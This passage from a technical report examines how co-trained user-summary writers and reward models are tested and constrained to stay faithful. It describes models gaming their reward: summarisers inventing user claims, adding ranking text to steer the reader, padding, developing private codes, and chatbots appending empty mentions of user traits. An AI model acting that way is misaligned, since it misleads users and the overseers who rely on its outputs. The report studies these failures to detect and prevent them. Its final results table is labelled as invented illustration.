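| Favourite category, Amazon | 0.011 | 0.024 | 218% |

The bottom two rows show how unstable the ratio becomes when the gains are small. Neither task was part of the training reward, and PaLM-2 S already scored 0.822 on favourite genres with the untrained summaries, which left less room to improve. The top two rows are more useful. With about 8,000 test examples per dataset, the 0.016 shortfall on MovieLens is roughly two standard errors, so even that may be partly due to chance.

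The training reader was frozen, so it couldn't learn a code. The 86% therefore gives a rough idea of how much a summariser loses by fitting itself to one reader's existing associations. If much less carried over from a co-trained pair, and especially if the share fell during training, a private code would be a plausible explanation. Both readers came from Google, though, and may share more associations than two models from different companies would.

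#### People and GPT-4 as outside readers

Gao and colleagues ran a reader swap to find out whether LangPTune's profiles had become a "secret code" that only the recommender could use. They showed crowdworkers and GPT-4 a profile and two films, and asked which film the user would watch next. One film was the correct answer and the other was picked at random from the test set. The test had 450 such questions.

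| Text about the user | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw list of past films, with details | 57.1% | 75.6% |
| Untrained profile | 54.7% | 73.3% |
| Trained profile | 58.9% | 76.7% |

People are particularly good outside readers because they don't share the hidden associations that language models may have in common. Their accuracy was 4.2 points higher with the trained profiles than with the untrained ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.201). The results make it unlikely that training turned the profiles into gibberish. They don't rule out a partial code, because Gao and colleagues don't report how the co-trained recommender did on the same two-film questions, so we can't calculate how much of its gain carried over to human readers.

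#### The PLUS summaries with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

Nam and colleagues gave their PRISM summaries to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and asked which of two responses the user had chosen. They randomised the order of the responses but kept it the same with and without the summary, so position bias couldn't explain the difference. The first two rows of the table cover users whose other conversations were in the training data.

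| Conversations | Pairs | GPT-4o, without → with summary | GPT-4.1, without → with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| About values | 277 | 65.7% → 77.3% | 75.5% → 78.7% |
| Controversial topics | 307 | 52.2% → 73.0% | 69.1% → 72.3% |
| New users | 308 | 65.9% → 72.1% | 74.35% → 74.35% |

With about 300 pairs per row, the standard error of each change is roughly 3 points. GPT-4o's 20.8-point rise on controversial topics is far too large to be due to chance. Its rise on new users is about two standard errors, and GPT-4.1's two gains are about one standard error each. For new users, GPT-4.1 got 229 of the 308 pairs right both times. The summaries may have corrected some of its predictions and made as many others wrong, or they may have changed nothing.

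The large rise should be read with some caution because GPT-4o started so low. Without a summary, it scored 52.2%, barely better than guessing, while GPT-4.1 scored 69.1% on the same pairs with the same information. Both models were prompted to answer "based on what you know about the user", but without a summary they had no information about the user. GPT-4o may have handled this lack of information badly on sensitive subjects, in which case almost any description of a user might have helped.

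Nam and colleagues' results show that the summaries are useful to at least one outside model, GPT-4o. But they didn't give GPT-4o the untrained summariser's text or another user's summary for comparison, so the results don't show how much of that usefulness came from co-training.

#### Why a newly trained reader can relearn the code

The outside reader must not learn from the co-trained output before the test, as Jethani and colleagues warned about selectors and predictors. If "prefers short answers" has come to mean that the user loves cats, a new reward model trained on 1,000 such summaries and the users' choices would soon learn the connection, and the coded summaries would appear to pass. Putting a few solved examples in GPT-4o's prompt could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

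An untrained chatbot avoids this problem but may be bad at the task for other reasons. A good compromise is a reward model that learned the task from different text. PLUS-untrained is one candidate, but the oracle is a better one on the simulated datasets. If the oracle predicted choices from the co-trained summaries almost as well as from the true statements it trained on, the summaries would have to describe the right qualities in recognisable English.

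A reader that shares no private conventions with the summariser can still apply a word in a way the user wouldn't. One PRISM summary described a user who values "personalization, autonomy, and balanced perspectives". When GPT-4 was given this summary and asked about the appeal of owning cats, it suggested that the animals' autonomy might suit the user's "appreciation for independence". But someone who values autonomy in a chatbot's answers doesn't necessarily like independent pets.

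### Rewording the summary

A paraphrase test checks whether the reward model depends on a summary's exact wording. The developer has an outside model rewrite each summary several times, gives the new versions to the co-trained reward model, and measures how much its accuracy falls. Translating the summaries into another language and back is an easy way to get more varied versions.

Suppose a reward model is right 60% of the time without summaries, 68% with the original summaries and 66% with paraphrases of them. Paraphrasing then removes a quarter of the gain from the summaries. If it changes the predicted choice in 10% of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the 2-point fall is about 1 point, so the fall would be weak evidence that the model depends on the summaries' wording.

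Accuracy can stay the same even when predictions change, because some go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. It is better to also record the share of predictions that change and the average change in the score difference.

A bad paraphrase can also lower accuracy by losing information. To check for this, the auditor can split the paraphrase into claims, compare them with the claims from the first test, and reject the paraphrase if any are missing, added or altered. This matters most for hedges and comparisons. A paraphrase can easily shorten "prefers detail, except on medical topics" to "prefers detail", and the reward model should respond differently to the two.

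The co-trained pair passes if it loses no more accuracy than the baseline, which is a reward model trained on the reference summariser's text and tested on paraphrases of it.

Wu and colleagues trained summarisers with differently worded prompts for both the summariser and the reader, and found that the rewards converged to a similar level. Because each summariser could adapt to its own prompt during training, this shows that the training method is robust to prompt wording, but not that a finished summary keeps its effect when someone rewords it.

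The main weakness of the paraphrase test is that it can miss a code based on meaning, like those Dingeto found in autoencoders. Detecting such a code requires changing the claim's meaning instead of its wording.

### Reversing a stated preference

The edit test comes closest to what users would do with their summaries. The developer reverses one preference, leaves the rest of the summary unchanged, and checks whether the reward model's scores change the way an ordinary reader would expect. If Ana's summary changes from "prefers detailed answers" to "prefers short answers", short responses should score higher and long ones lower.

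The predicted choice need not always reverse. Suppose the reward model gives the long response a lead of 0.5 when the summary doesn't mention length, because most people prefer that response. If "prefers detailed answers" adds 0.3 and "prefers short answers" subtracts 0.3, replacing the first phrase with the second cuts the lead from 0.8 to 0.2, and the chance of the long response from 69% to 55%. The reward model has used both phrases correctly, yet it predicts the same choice. If each phrase shifted the lead by 1.0 instead, it would go from 1.5 to −0.5 and the prediction would reverse. The change in the lead is therefore a better measure than the number of reversals.

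The test needs two kinds of preference pair:

- Target pairs differ mainly in the edited quality, such as a long and a short answer with the same content. The edit should move their scores in the expected direction.
- Control pairs are alike in that quality and differ in something else, such as two equally long answers about cats and dogs. The edit should leave their scores almost unchanged.

To judge whether a control pair is "almost unchanged" by an edit, compare its movement with the movement caused by paraphrasing. If rewording a summary typically moves a control pair by 0.1, an edit that moves it by 0.15 is no cause for concern, but one that moves it by 0.8 suggests that the edited phrase carries more information for the reward model than it would for a person. The summariser and reward model pass if nearly all the target pairs move in the right direction and the control pairs move no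 more than they do under paraphrase.

Simulated users allow a stricter test, because the developer knows which choices an edited summary should predict. On P2, where the two types of user disagree on every pair, the developer can change a summary to describe the other type. The reward model should then predict that type's choices about as well as it does for users who actually belong to it. On Pets, changing "cat" to "dog" throughout a summary should make nearly every correct prediction wrong for the original user.

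#### Who has tried editing profiles

Researchers have run edit tests on recommenders, but nobody appears to have published one on a co-trained summariser and reward model. Nam and colleagues only propose letting users edit their summaries, and Gao and colleagues leave a study of manual changes to future work.

The closest precedent is *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024). They prompted language models to write profiles from people's reviews of films and hotels, then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to predict ratings from the profiles. The models that wrote the profiles were not trained on GPT-2's results, so training could not create a code shared between them and GPT-2, although GPT-2 could still learn odd associations on its own.

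Ramos and colleagues then edited the profiles to see how the recommendations changed, and conclude that written profiles make preferences easier to adjust.

When a summariser and reward model are trained together, the reward model may fail to respond as expected to an edited summary even if the two haven't developed a private code. If the PLUS summariser mostly writes what users like, the reward model may rarely see a phrase such as "dislikes jargon" and so have little chance to learn how it should affect scores.

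The editing method also matters. *SteerEval* (2026) compared several ways of changing text profiles to steer recommendations and found that all had some success. Having a language model revise the whole profile may have worked best, because this is the least likely to leave text that contradicts the change. The trained Pets summary mentions an interest in cats and also excludes dogs, so an edit that reversed only the first statement would describe someone who likes neither. A developer who sees a weak response should check for leftover statements like this before blaming the reward model.

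Besides reversing a preference, testers can delete one or add one. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes users deleting a preference that the system inferred wrongly, or adding a new one, such as an interest in horror films. Deleting "prefers detailed answers" from Ana's summary should bring the scores close to those for a summary that never mentioned length. Adding "dislikes jargon" tests whether the reward model scores answers correctly for a preference that the summariser might rarely write.

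An edit test only covers the statements someone thinks to change. It would miss a code that depends on what the summary leaves out, such as mentioning tone only for people who dislike jargon. It also doesn't check whether the original claim was true. If the summariser invents "owns two cats" and the reward model responds sensibly when the claim is changed to "owns two dogs", the pair still passes.

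### Moving to content the pair has never trained on

A developer can test whether the two models handle a kind of preference that never came up in training. Plain English can express such a preference, but a code works only for meanings the models have already learned to share.

Nam and colleagues did this with Pets. They trained the models on users who preferred cats or dogs, then tested them on 200 examples from users who preferred rabbits or birds. The summariser received past choices about the new animals, and the reward model had to choose between a response about rabbits and one about birds.

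| Reward model | Accuracy on rabbits and birds |
|---|---|
| Shared | 49.5 ± 6.5% |
| Variational preference learning (VPL) | 44.8 ± 10.0% |
| Full history | 72.5 ± 7.8% |
| PLUS-untrained | 85.8 ± 10.0% |
| PLUS | 93.7 ± 10.0% |
| Oracle | 100 ± 0% |

PLUS, VPL and the full-history model had all been almost perfect on cats and dogs. With the new animals, PLUS lost only about six points, while VPL did no better than guessing, as one would expect if it had learned a convention that covered only cats and dogs.

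Whether co-training improved the ability to handle new animals is uncertain. PLUS scored 7.8 points higher than PLUS-untrained, but each figure is an average of only three training runs. If the margins are 95% intervals, as the paper states, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors, and with so few runs it would take about 2.8 to reach the usual threshold for significance. (The same caption also calls the margins standard deviations, which would make the difference less than one standard error.)

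Much of PLUS's ability to extract user information probably came from the language models' existing knowledge of English, and co-training at least didn't destroy it. The untrained summariser already showed most of this ability, and the oracle reached 100% after training only on sentences about cats and dogs. Nam and colleagues conclude that PLUS has learned a general way of extracting user information, but these scores suggest a more modest reading.

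Animals are an easy case because the summary can name what distinguishes the responses. A harder test would hold out a quality of the writing. For instance, a summariser and reward model trained on users who value helpfulness or honesty could be tested on users who value truthfulness or instruction following. The UltraFeedback ratings already contain the data needed for this test.

To pass, the pair should do clearly better than a shared model on the new content and no worse than the untrained summariser with its own reward model. If the pair fails, it may have relied on a code, or it may simply have learned too little about preferences in general. Even a pair that passes may still have a code, since the two models can use plain English for rabbits and keep an old code for cats.

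### Asking the people described

Users know things about themselves that their records don't contain, so the last test is to ask them. Each user rates each claim in their summary as right, wrong or unsure, then says whether anything important is missing. No other test in the sequence looks for preferences that the summariser left out.

People may accept flattering or vague statements that would fit anyone, so the list should also contain unlabelled claims from strangers' summaries. If users accept 85% of the claims from their own summaries and 80% of those from strangers' summaries, the summaries contain little that is personal. A pass requires a clear gap between the two rates, few claims that users call wrong, and no common complaint about what is missing.

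Ramos and colleagues report a user study that found their profiles fluent, informative, concise and relevant, but a profile with all these qualities can still be wrong about the user's tastes.

#### What self-report can miss

What people say they value can differ from what they choose. Nam and colleagues print three users' summaries beside their answers to PRISM's survey, in which people rated eight qualities from 0 to 100. All three summaries describe users who value diversity and detail, but in the survey diversity ranked last for one user, seventh for another and fifth for the third.

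| User | Rating for diversity | Rank among the eight qualities | Highest-rated qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 71 | 8th | Creativity, fluency, factuality, personalisation and helpfulness, all 100 |
| Second | 89 | 7th | Values, creativity, factuality, safety, personalisation and helpfulness, all 100 |
| Third | 61 | 5th | Factuality, 100 |

The summaries might be wrong, or users might like varied perspectives more in practice than they thought when they filled in the survey. Users may also have taken "diversity" to mean something else. Neither the survey nor the summaries are clearly the better guide, since the reward model given survey answers and the one given PLUS summaries were about equally accurate on known users.

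The survey also shows the limits of asking people what matters to them. The second user gave six qualities the maximum score, which doesn't show what they would give up when a response can't have everything. Asking Ana whether she likes detail is less informative than asking whether she would accept a longer answer to get it. It would help to ask such questions as a choice between two responses that neither model has seen.

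Even careful questioning of the user will miss some errors. Ana can judge whether "prefers long answers" is true of her, but not whether the phrase makes the reward model favour text about cats. She might notice the problem if she could edit the summary and see the new ranking of responses, which would combine her knowledge of her own tastes with the edit test.

### Which test finds which failure

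No single test covers both parts of faithfulness. The claim audit and the users' answers test whether the summary is true, while the reader swap, the rewording and the edits test how the reward model uses it.

| Failure | Tests likely to find it | Tests that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| An invented claim that any reader would take literally, such as "owns two cats" | Claim audit, asking the user | Reader swap, paraphrase, edit |
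| A code that depends on particular words | Paraphrase, reader swap | Claim audit, asking the user |
| A false claim that stands for something else | Claim audit, reader swap, edit with control pairs | Paraphrase, shuffled summaries |
| A true claim that stands for something else | Edit with control pairs, reader swap | Claim audit, paraphrase, asking the user |
| Conventions that cover only the training content | Unseen content, reader swap | Shuffled summaries on familiar content |
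| A generic profile | Shuffled summaries, asking the user with strangers' claims mixed in | Claim audit, paraphrase, edit |
| An important preference left out | Asking the user what is missing | Claim audit, paraphrase, edit |

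## Constraining training so that summaries stay faithful

Constraints on training are meant to prevent faults that tests can find only after they have formed. They change the reward, the reader, or the text that passes between the summariser and the reader. Most published constraints on user summaries come from systems with a frozen reader, where private codes can't develop, so they are better evidence about invented or bloated summaries than about codes.

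### A stronger KL penalty

Raising β penalises the summariser more for departing from the reference summariser's wording. This mainly prevents garbled text and odd phrases. The penalty is small when the summariser gives a familiar phrase a new meaning, and it doesn't apply to the reward model.

Developers have kept the penalty small. Wu and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.01 and Arora and colleagues 0.001, although their rewards are on different scales. Nam and colleagues tried both values and found that 0.001 worked better on Pets and PRISM. Accuracy may therefore conflict with closeness to ordinary wording, since some of the gain could come from text the reference summariser would rarely write. But the Pets run lasted only about 15 rounds, so the stronger penalty may instead have slowed learning. Nam and colleagues don't report the accuracy at each setting or compare the summaries.

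A developer could measure how much accuracy and faithfulness conflict by training with β at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, then comparing prediction accuracy and the share of supported claims. Even at 0.1, the largest possible gain in prediction would outweigh the penalty for a phrase that the reference summariser writes once in 1,000 summaries, so the summariser could still write a plain statement such as "prefers cats". A higher β needs no extra model, so its main drawbacks are slower learning and perhaps lower accuracy.

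### Limits on length and format

Wu and colleagues add a length term to the prediction reward in RLPF:

length reward = min[0.0001, 0.003 × (target length − length)]

A summary 100 tokens over the target length loses 0.3 in reward. The prediction reward is 1 or 0, so the extra text offsets this penalty only if it raises the reader's chance of picking the right item by at least 30 percentage points. A summary under the target gains at most 0.0001, so there is almost no incentive to shorten it further.

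When Wu and colleagues varied the target summary length on MovieLens, longer summaries generally led to better predictions but got lower ratings from an automated judge. A longer summary can include more useful details but also more unsupported ones. However, the judge's criteria also included conciseness, so the lower ratings don't prove that the longer summaries were less accurate.

Arora and colleagues had a more urgent reason to limit length, because without a constraint their summaries grew so quickly that the researchers stopped training early. Asking for two or three sentences in the prompt slowed the growth but didn't stop it. They then deducted 0.00001 × (length − 150)² from the reward of any summary over 150 tokens, and the average length settled at about 150 tokens. This penalty is smaller than RLPF's for small overshoots. A summary 50 tokens over the limit loses 0.025, compared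 with 0.15 under RLPF's formula, but at 300 tokens over, both deduct 0.9.

Shortening a summary can make it less useful for prediction. Arora and colleagues gave their summaries to a model that predicts clicks on job adverts and measured the AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one. The AUC was 0.769 with the whole summary, 0.759 with the first three lines and 0.747 with the first two, compared with 0.743 for the existing hand-made features. Cutting a finished summary is harsher than training the summariser to write a short one, but keeping only two lines still lost most of the gain over the hand-made features.

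A length limit on summaries prevents padding and leaves little room for a long code. It can't stop a code that needs only one phrase, and it may lead the summariser to drop qualifications such as "except on medical topics".

#### The format penalty

The LinkedIn summariser sometimes added material meant to steer the reader. One summary ended with a "Relevance Ranking" of four jobs, with Warehouse Manager first. The member's record did not always support such additions. Because they always came in a new paragraph, Arora and colleagues set the reward to −1 for any summary with more than one paragraph. They report that this was enough to keep the text grounded in the record.

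The rule blocks only the place where the material appeared, so the same material can return elsewhere. For example, the log-probability summary that called certain jobs extremely relevant is a single paragraph, and a PLUS summariser could write "the longer response is the better choice" in its only paragraph. Format rules take almost no effort to apply, but each one covers only an exploit that somebody has already noticed.

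Changing the prediction task may remove the incentive. When the reader had to rank five jobs instead of judging one, Arora and colleagues needed no format penalty, and a language model judged 89% of the summaries' content accurate. The ranking reward was less useful for predicting clicks (AUC 0.749). PRISM would allow a similar reward, because participants rated up to four responses to their opening prompt.

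### Changing the reader

The constraints so far act on the summariser. But a private code works only if the reader learns it, and a developer could interfere with that learning in at least four ways. All four are proposals for user summaries, supported by reasoning about how the loss works.

The first constraint is to reward the summariser for helping several readers. Readers that all train on the same summaries can all learn the same code, so at least one should be frozen. Suppose that replacing "prefers cats" with a code raises the co-trained reader's probability of the user's choice from 73% to 80% but lowers the frozen reader's from 73% to 50%. With log-probability as the reward, the co-trained reader's reward rises by 0.09 and the frozen reader's falls by 0.38. If the summariser's reward is a weighted average of the two, the code increases it only when the frozen reader has less than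 about 20% of the weight.

However, the summariser could write "prefers cats" and then add the code, which would still improve the co-trained reader's predictions without making the frozen reader's worse. A tight length limit makes this harder. The frozen reader also adds computation, and it may discourage statements that only a trained reader could use.

The developer could erase conventions that the reader has learned by resetting it, for example every 40 rounds, to a version trained on the reference summariser's text. The restored reader could soon relearn a code that is still in the summaries, so the developer should keep the reader fixed for a few rounds while the summariser trains against it. Each reset temporarily lowers accuracy and makes the critic's estimates outdated. With this schedule, PLUS's run on UltraFeedback-P4, which lasts about 156 rounds, would have time for three resets,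 while its Pets run would end before the first.

Training on paraphrases is meant to prevent codes that depend on exact wording. An outside model rewrites each summary, and both the summariser's reward and the reader's update use the rewritten text. A code based on meaning would survive the rewriting. On UltraFeedback-P4, one pass through the data would take 40,000 extra generations. Dingeto used differently phrased text to test for codes, so his results don't show whether training on such text prevents them.

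Mixing in summaries from the reference summariser would weaken any new meanings that phrases acquire in co-training. Suppose "prefers short answers" describes a cat lover 90% of the time in the co-trained summaries and 52% of the time in the reference ones. A reader trained only on the co-trained summaries would learn to give text about cats a lead of about 2.2 when the phrase appears. With equal numbers of both kinds of summary, and the phrase equally common in each, the share falls to 71% and the best lead to 0.9. Using the phrase as a code for cat lovers would still improve the reader's predictions, but by less. The developer can write the reference summaries once and reuse them, but half of the reader's training would be on less informative text.

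### Rewarding supported claims

A more direct approach is to have a checker compare each summary with the user's record and deduct reward for every unsupported claim. If inventing "owns two cats" raises the probability of Ana's choice from 73% to 80%, the reward rises by 0.09, the gain in log-probability. A checker that catches two inventions in three would have to deduct about 0.14 for each one it catches to cancel that gain. Training would then favour the inventions the checker misses, so the share it catches would probably fall.

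The summariser can also exploit how the checker counts claims. If the reward is the share of claims that are supported, the summariser can raise it by adding easily supported claims such as "writes in English". If each unsupported claim carries a fixed penalty, it can merge several such claims into one or write vaguely. Strict checking may therefore produce generic profiles, especially on PRISM, where three past choices can't firmly support many preferences.

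Dingeto observed this kind of exploitation in a model that describes activations. He used two training methods to reward the model for writing clauses that the reconstruction depended on. The reward rose with both methods, but an independent audit of individual claims found no improvement. The model had mostly merged and repackaged its sentences. In a separate experiment on a small language model, rewarding truth directly did not make the descriptions more accurate either.

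The closest test on user summaries is the RLAIF baseline of Wu and colleagues. The summariser's reward was a score from 1 to 10 given by Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was instructed to consider each summary's coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The table shows how often the frozen reader then predicted the user's next item correctly.

| Dataset | Untrained summariser | Trained on the judge's score | Trained on prediction |
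|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 2015 | 60.7% | 51.9% | 71.9% |
| Amazon Books | 66.4% | 65.4% | 70.9% |
| Google Local Review | 48.3% | 45.8% | 56.0% |

Training on the judge's score (RLAIF) made the summaries less useful than those from the untrained model, and it did not reliably make them more factual than RLPF's. Even on Amazon Books, where RLAIF did better in the factuality comparison, one of its summaries describes a reader who wants paperbacks and e-books, although the record contains only titles and ratings. A checker that assessed each claim separately might work better than a single score for four qualities, and adding the prediction reward should keep the summaries useful.

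A developer can instead use the checker without training against it, by having the summariser write five summaries and keeping the best supported one. This helped little in Dingeto's tests, where the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%, because accurate descriptions were rare among the candidates. Accurate candidates may be more common among user summaries. If each summary had a 60% chance of being fully supported, and the errors were independent, at least one of the five would be fully supported 99% of the time. But the same mistake will often recur across summaries of the same user, and writing five summaries takes five times as much compute.

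#### Support does not control use

Checking claims against the record cannot stop the reward model from using a true claim for an unintended purpose. Preventing that would require an extra term in the reward model's loss. A developer could reverse claims during training, as in the edit test, and add a penalty proportional to the squared change in the score difference on control pairs. The edits must be accurate, so the choice of editing model matters. One that Dingeto tried often changed surrounding text, but another made valid edits 99.3% of the time. The penalty would cover only the kinds of claim and response used in training, so the final edit test would need to use different kinds.

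### Reward models that write critiques

A reward model can also give high scores to responses that mention the user's traits without really being personalised. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, trained chatbots to adapt their responses to a written description of the user. With an ordinary reward model, the chatbots learned to follow their answers with a short note mentioning the user's traits. The reward rose sharply, but the answers improved little.

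Their replacement writes a critique, then scores the response from −5 to +5 for helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness. The personalisation score is meant to penalise details about the user that are irrelevant or mechanically inserted. The chatbot revises its response using the critique, then trains on all the original responses and half of the revised ones.

A 7-billion-parameter chatbot's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 53.1% with standard PPO to 64.1% with the method that uses critiques. That comparison changes both the reward model and the training procedure, so it doesn't show how much the critiques contributed. Another drawback is that a second model has to write a critique of every response, and training that model required about 22,000 examples with critiques by GPT-4o-mini.

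Zhu and colleagues take the description of the user as given, so their method can't check whether it is true. The method is most relevant to PLUS when a chatbot later uses the summary to write responses. Some of the GPT-4 responses that Nam and colleagues print mention the user's traits, including one whose conclusion begins "Given the importance you place on safety and constructive advice". A reward model given survey answers judged those responses, and such remarks may have contributed to their 72% win rate.

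The same idea could be adapted to the summariser, though for user summaries this remains a proposal. A critic would read the record and the summary, point out that no past choice supports the claim about short answers, and ask for a revision. This would identify the faulty claim, whereas the PLUS reward is one number for the whole text. However, the summariser could learn to exploit the critic as it could any other checker, and the critic's written reasons may not be what determined its scores.

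### Clearer evidence about the user

Dingeto's most effective remedy was to train the underlying model to keep chosen facts easy to recover. During training, his method, RECAP, uses small predictors to predict those facts from the model's activations and adds their errors to the model's loss.

In the synthetic runs, no codes appeared with RECAP, and it barely worsened the model's ordinary predictions. The results were weaker for Pythia-160M. The share of stated words that were true rose from 6% to 44%, but the reconstruction still depended on many false words. The benefit was limited to the chosen facts, and most of it disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the extra predictors.

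Training can't add information to a user's record, but a developer can collect more data or ask the summariser only about preferences that the record can reveal. One way to find these preferences is to train a simple classifier on the records and see whether it predicts, for instance, which users tend to choose longer responses. If it can't, a summary that mentions length is probably a guess. Restricting the summariser in this way would give new users with short records very little personalisation.

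Clearer evidence should also make a checker harder to fool. Dingeto replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones, choosing those that lowered the reconstruction score least. A classifier reading the activation still ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time with RECAP, but only 51% without it, which is no better than chance. By analogy, a checker may be hard to fool about a claim like "asks about cats" but easy to fool about a preference for length inferred from three choices.

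### Comparing the constraints

| Constraint | What it mainly blocks | What still gets through | Tested on user summaries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher β | Garbled or unusual wording | Familiar phrases with new meanings | Partly; lower β worked better on two datasets |
| Length term | Padding and long codes | Codes of a word or two | Yes, with frozen readers |
| Format penalty | Extra paragraphs aimed at the reader | The same content in one paragraph | Yes, with a frozen reader |
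| Additional frozen reader | Codes that replace plain statements | Codes added to plain statements | Proposed |
| Reader resets | Conventions the reader has learned | Codes it can quickly relearn | Proposed |
| Training on paraphrases | Codes in exact wording | Codes based on meaning | Proposed |
| Mixed-in reference summaries | Strong new meanings | Weaker versions of them | Proposed |
| Reward for supported claims | Obvious inventions | Inventions the checker misses, true claims used for something else | Only as part of a general quality score |
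| Critique-writing reward model | Empty mentions of the user's traits | Errors in the summary itself | No, tested on responses |
| Clearer user records | Guesses from faint evidence | Misuse of well-supported claims | Proposed; a related method worked on activations |

### A plan for one training run

Suppose a developer has data like PRISM's, with 1,308 people and about 20 preference pairs each. The developer trains on 900 people, uses 100 for checks during the run, and keeps the other 308 for the final test. At 256 pairs per round, one pass through the training data takes about 70 rounds.

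The run starts with a reward model trained on the reference summariser's text. The developer freezes one copy and trains another alongside the summariser, giving the frozen copy a quarter of the weight in the summariser's reward. If the frozen copy does no better with a person's own summary than with someone else's, its reward is mostly noise, and the developer should replace it with an open chatbot that can use the summaries. For the first few rounds, the developer trains only the critic, as in RLPF, where this warm-up lasted 100 steps.

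The other settings are a β of 0.01, a limit of 100 words, a length penalty above about 130 tokens and a penalty for extra paragraphs. The claim checker stays out of the reward because it is a better test if the summariser has never trained against it.

In every round, the developer logs the average reward from each reader, the KL divergence per summary and the average length. Every 14 rounds, the developer saves both models and runs a fuller set of checks on the 100 people:

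- The accuracy of the co-trained reader and an outside chatbot, each with the person's own summary, another person's and none.
- The share of about 500 claims that the record supports, with a list of unsupported phrases that recur.
- The change in scores on control pairs when someone reverses a claim, compared with the change under paraphrase.

The outside chatbot never contributes to the reward, but the developer uses its results to help decide when to stop training, so it can't also be used for the final evaluation. For that, the developer reserves a group of people and a chatbot from a different company, and shows them nothing until training is over.

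The invented figures below show how the checks might go. Both accuracy columns are for people's own summaries.

| Round | Co-trained reader | Outside chatbot | Supported claims | Change on control pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 60.0% | 88% | 0.10 |
| 14 | 62.4% | 61.9% | 88% | 0.11 |
| 28 | 64.3% | 63.6% | 87% | 0.12 |
| 42 | 65.8% | 63.4% | 84% | 0.24 |
| 56 | 67.1% | 62.5% | 80% | 0.41 |

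A sensible rule is to stop when the co-trained reader has improved at two checks in a row and the outside chatbot has not improved at either. Here that happens at round 56, and the developer goes back to the models from round 28. With about 2,000 pairs, the standard error of a change in accuracy is roughly one point, so the result at round 42 alone would not justify stopping. The other columns also support stopping at round 56, since supported claims have fallen by about three standard errors since round 28 and reversing a claim now moves unrelated choices more than three times as much.

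Two other results should end the run early. If users' own summaries help no more than other people's by round 28, the summaries are probably generic, and more training is unlikely to be the best remedy. If the share of supported claims falls more than five percentage points below the reference summariser's, the developer should stop even if both readers are still improving, because an invented claim can help any reader.

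After choosing round 28, the developer freezes that round's summariser and trains the reward model a little longer on its summaries, as Nam and colleagues suggest. The reward model could still pick up odd associations, so the developer has to repeat the edit test. The reserved chatbot and the human readers receive summaries of the 308 new people only after that test. If the summaries fail and the developer changes the settings in response, the next run needs a new final group and new readers.
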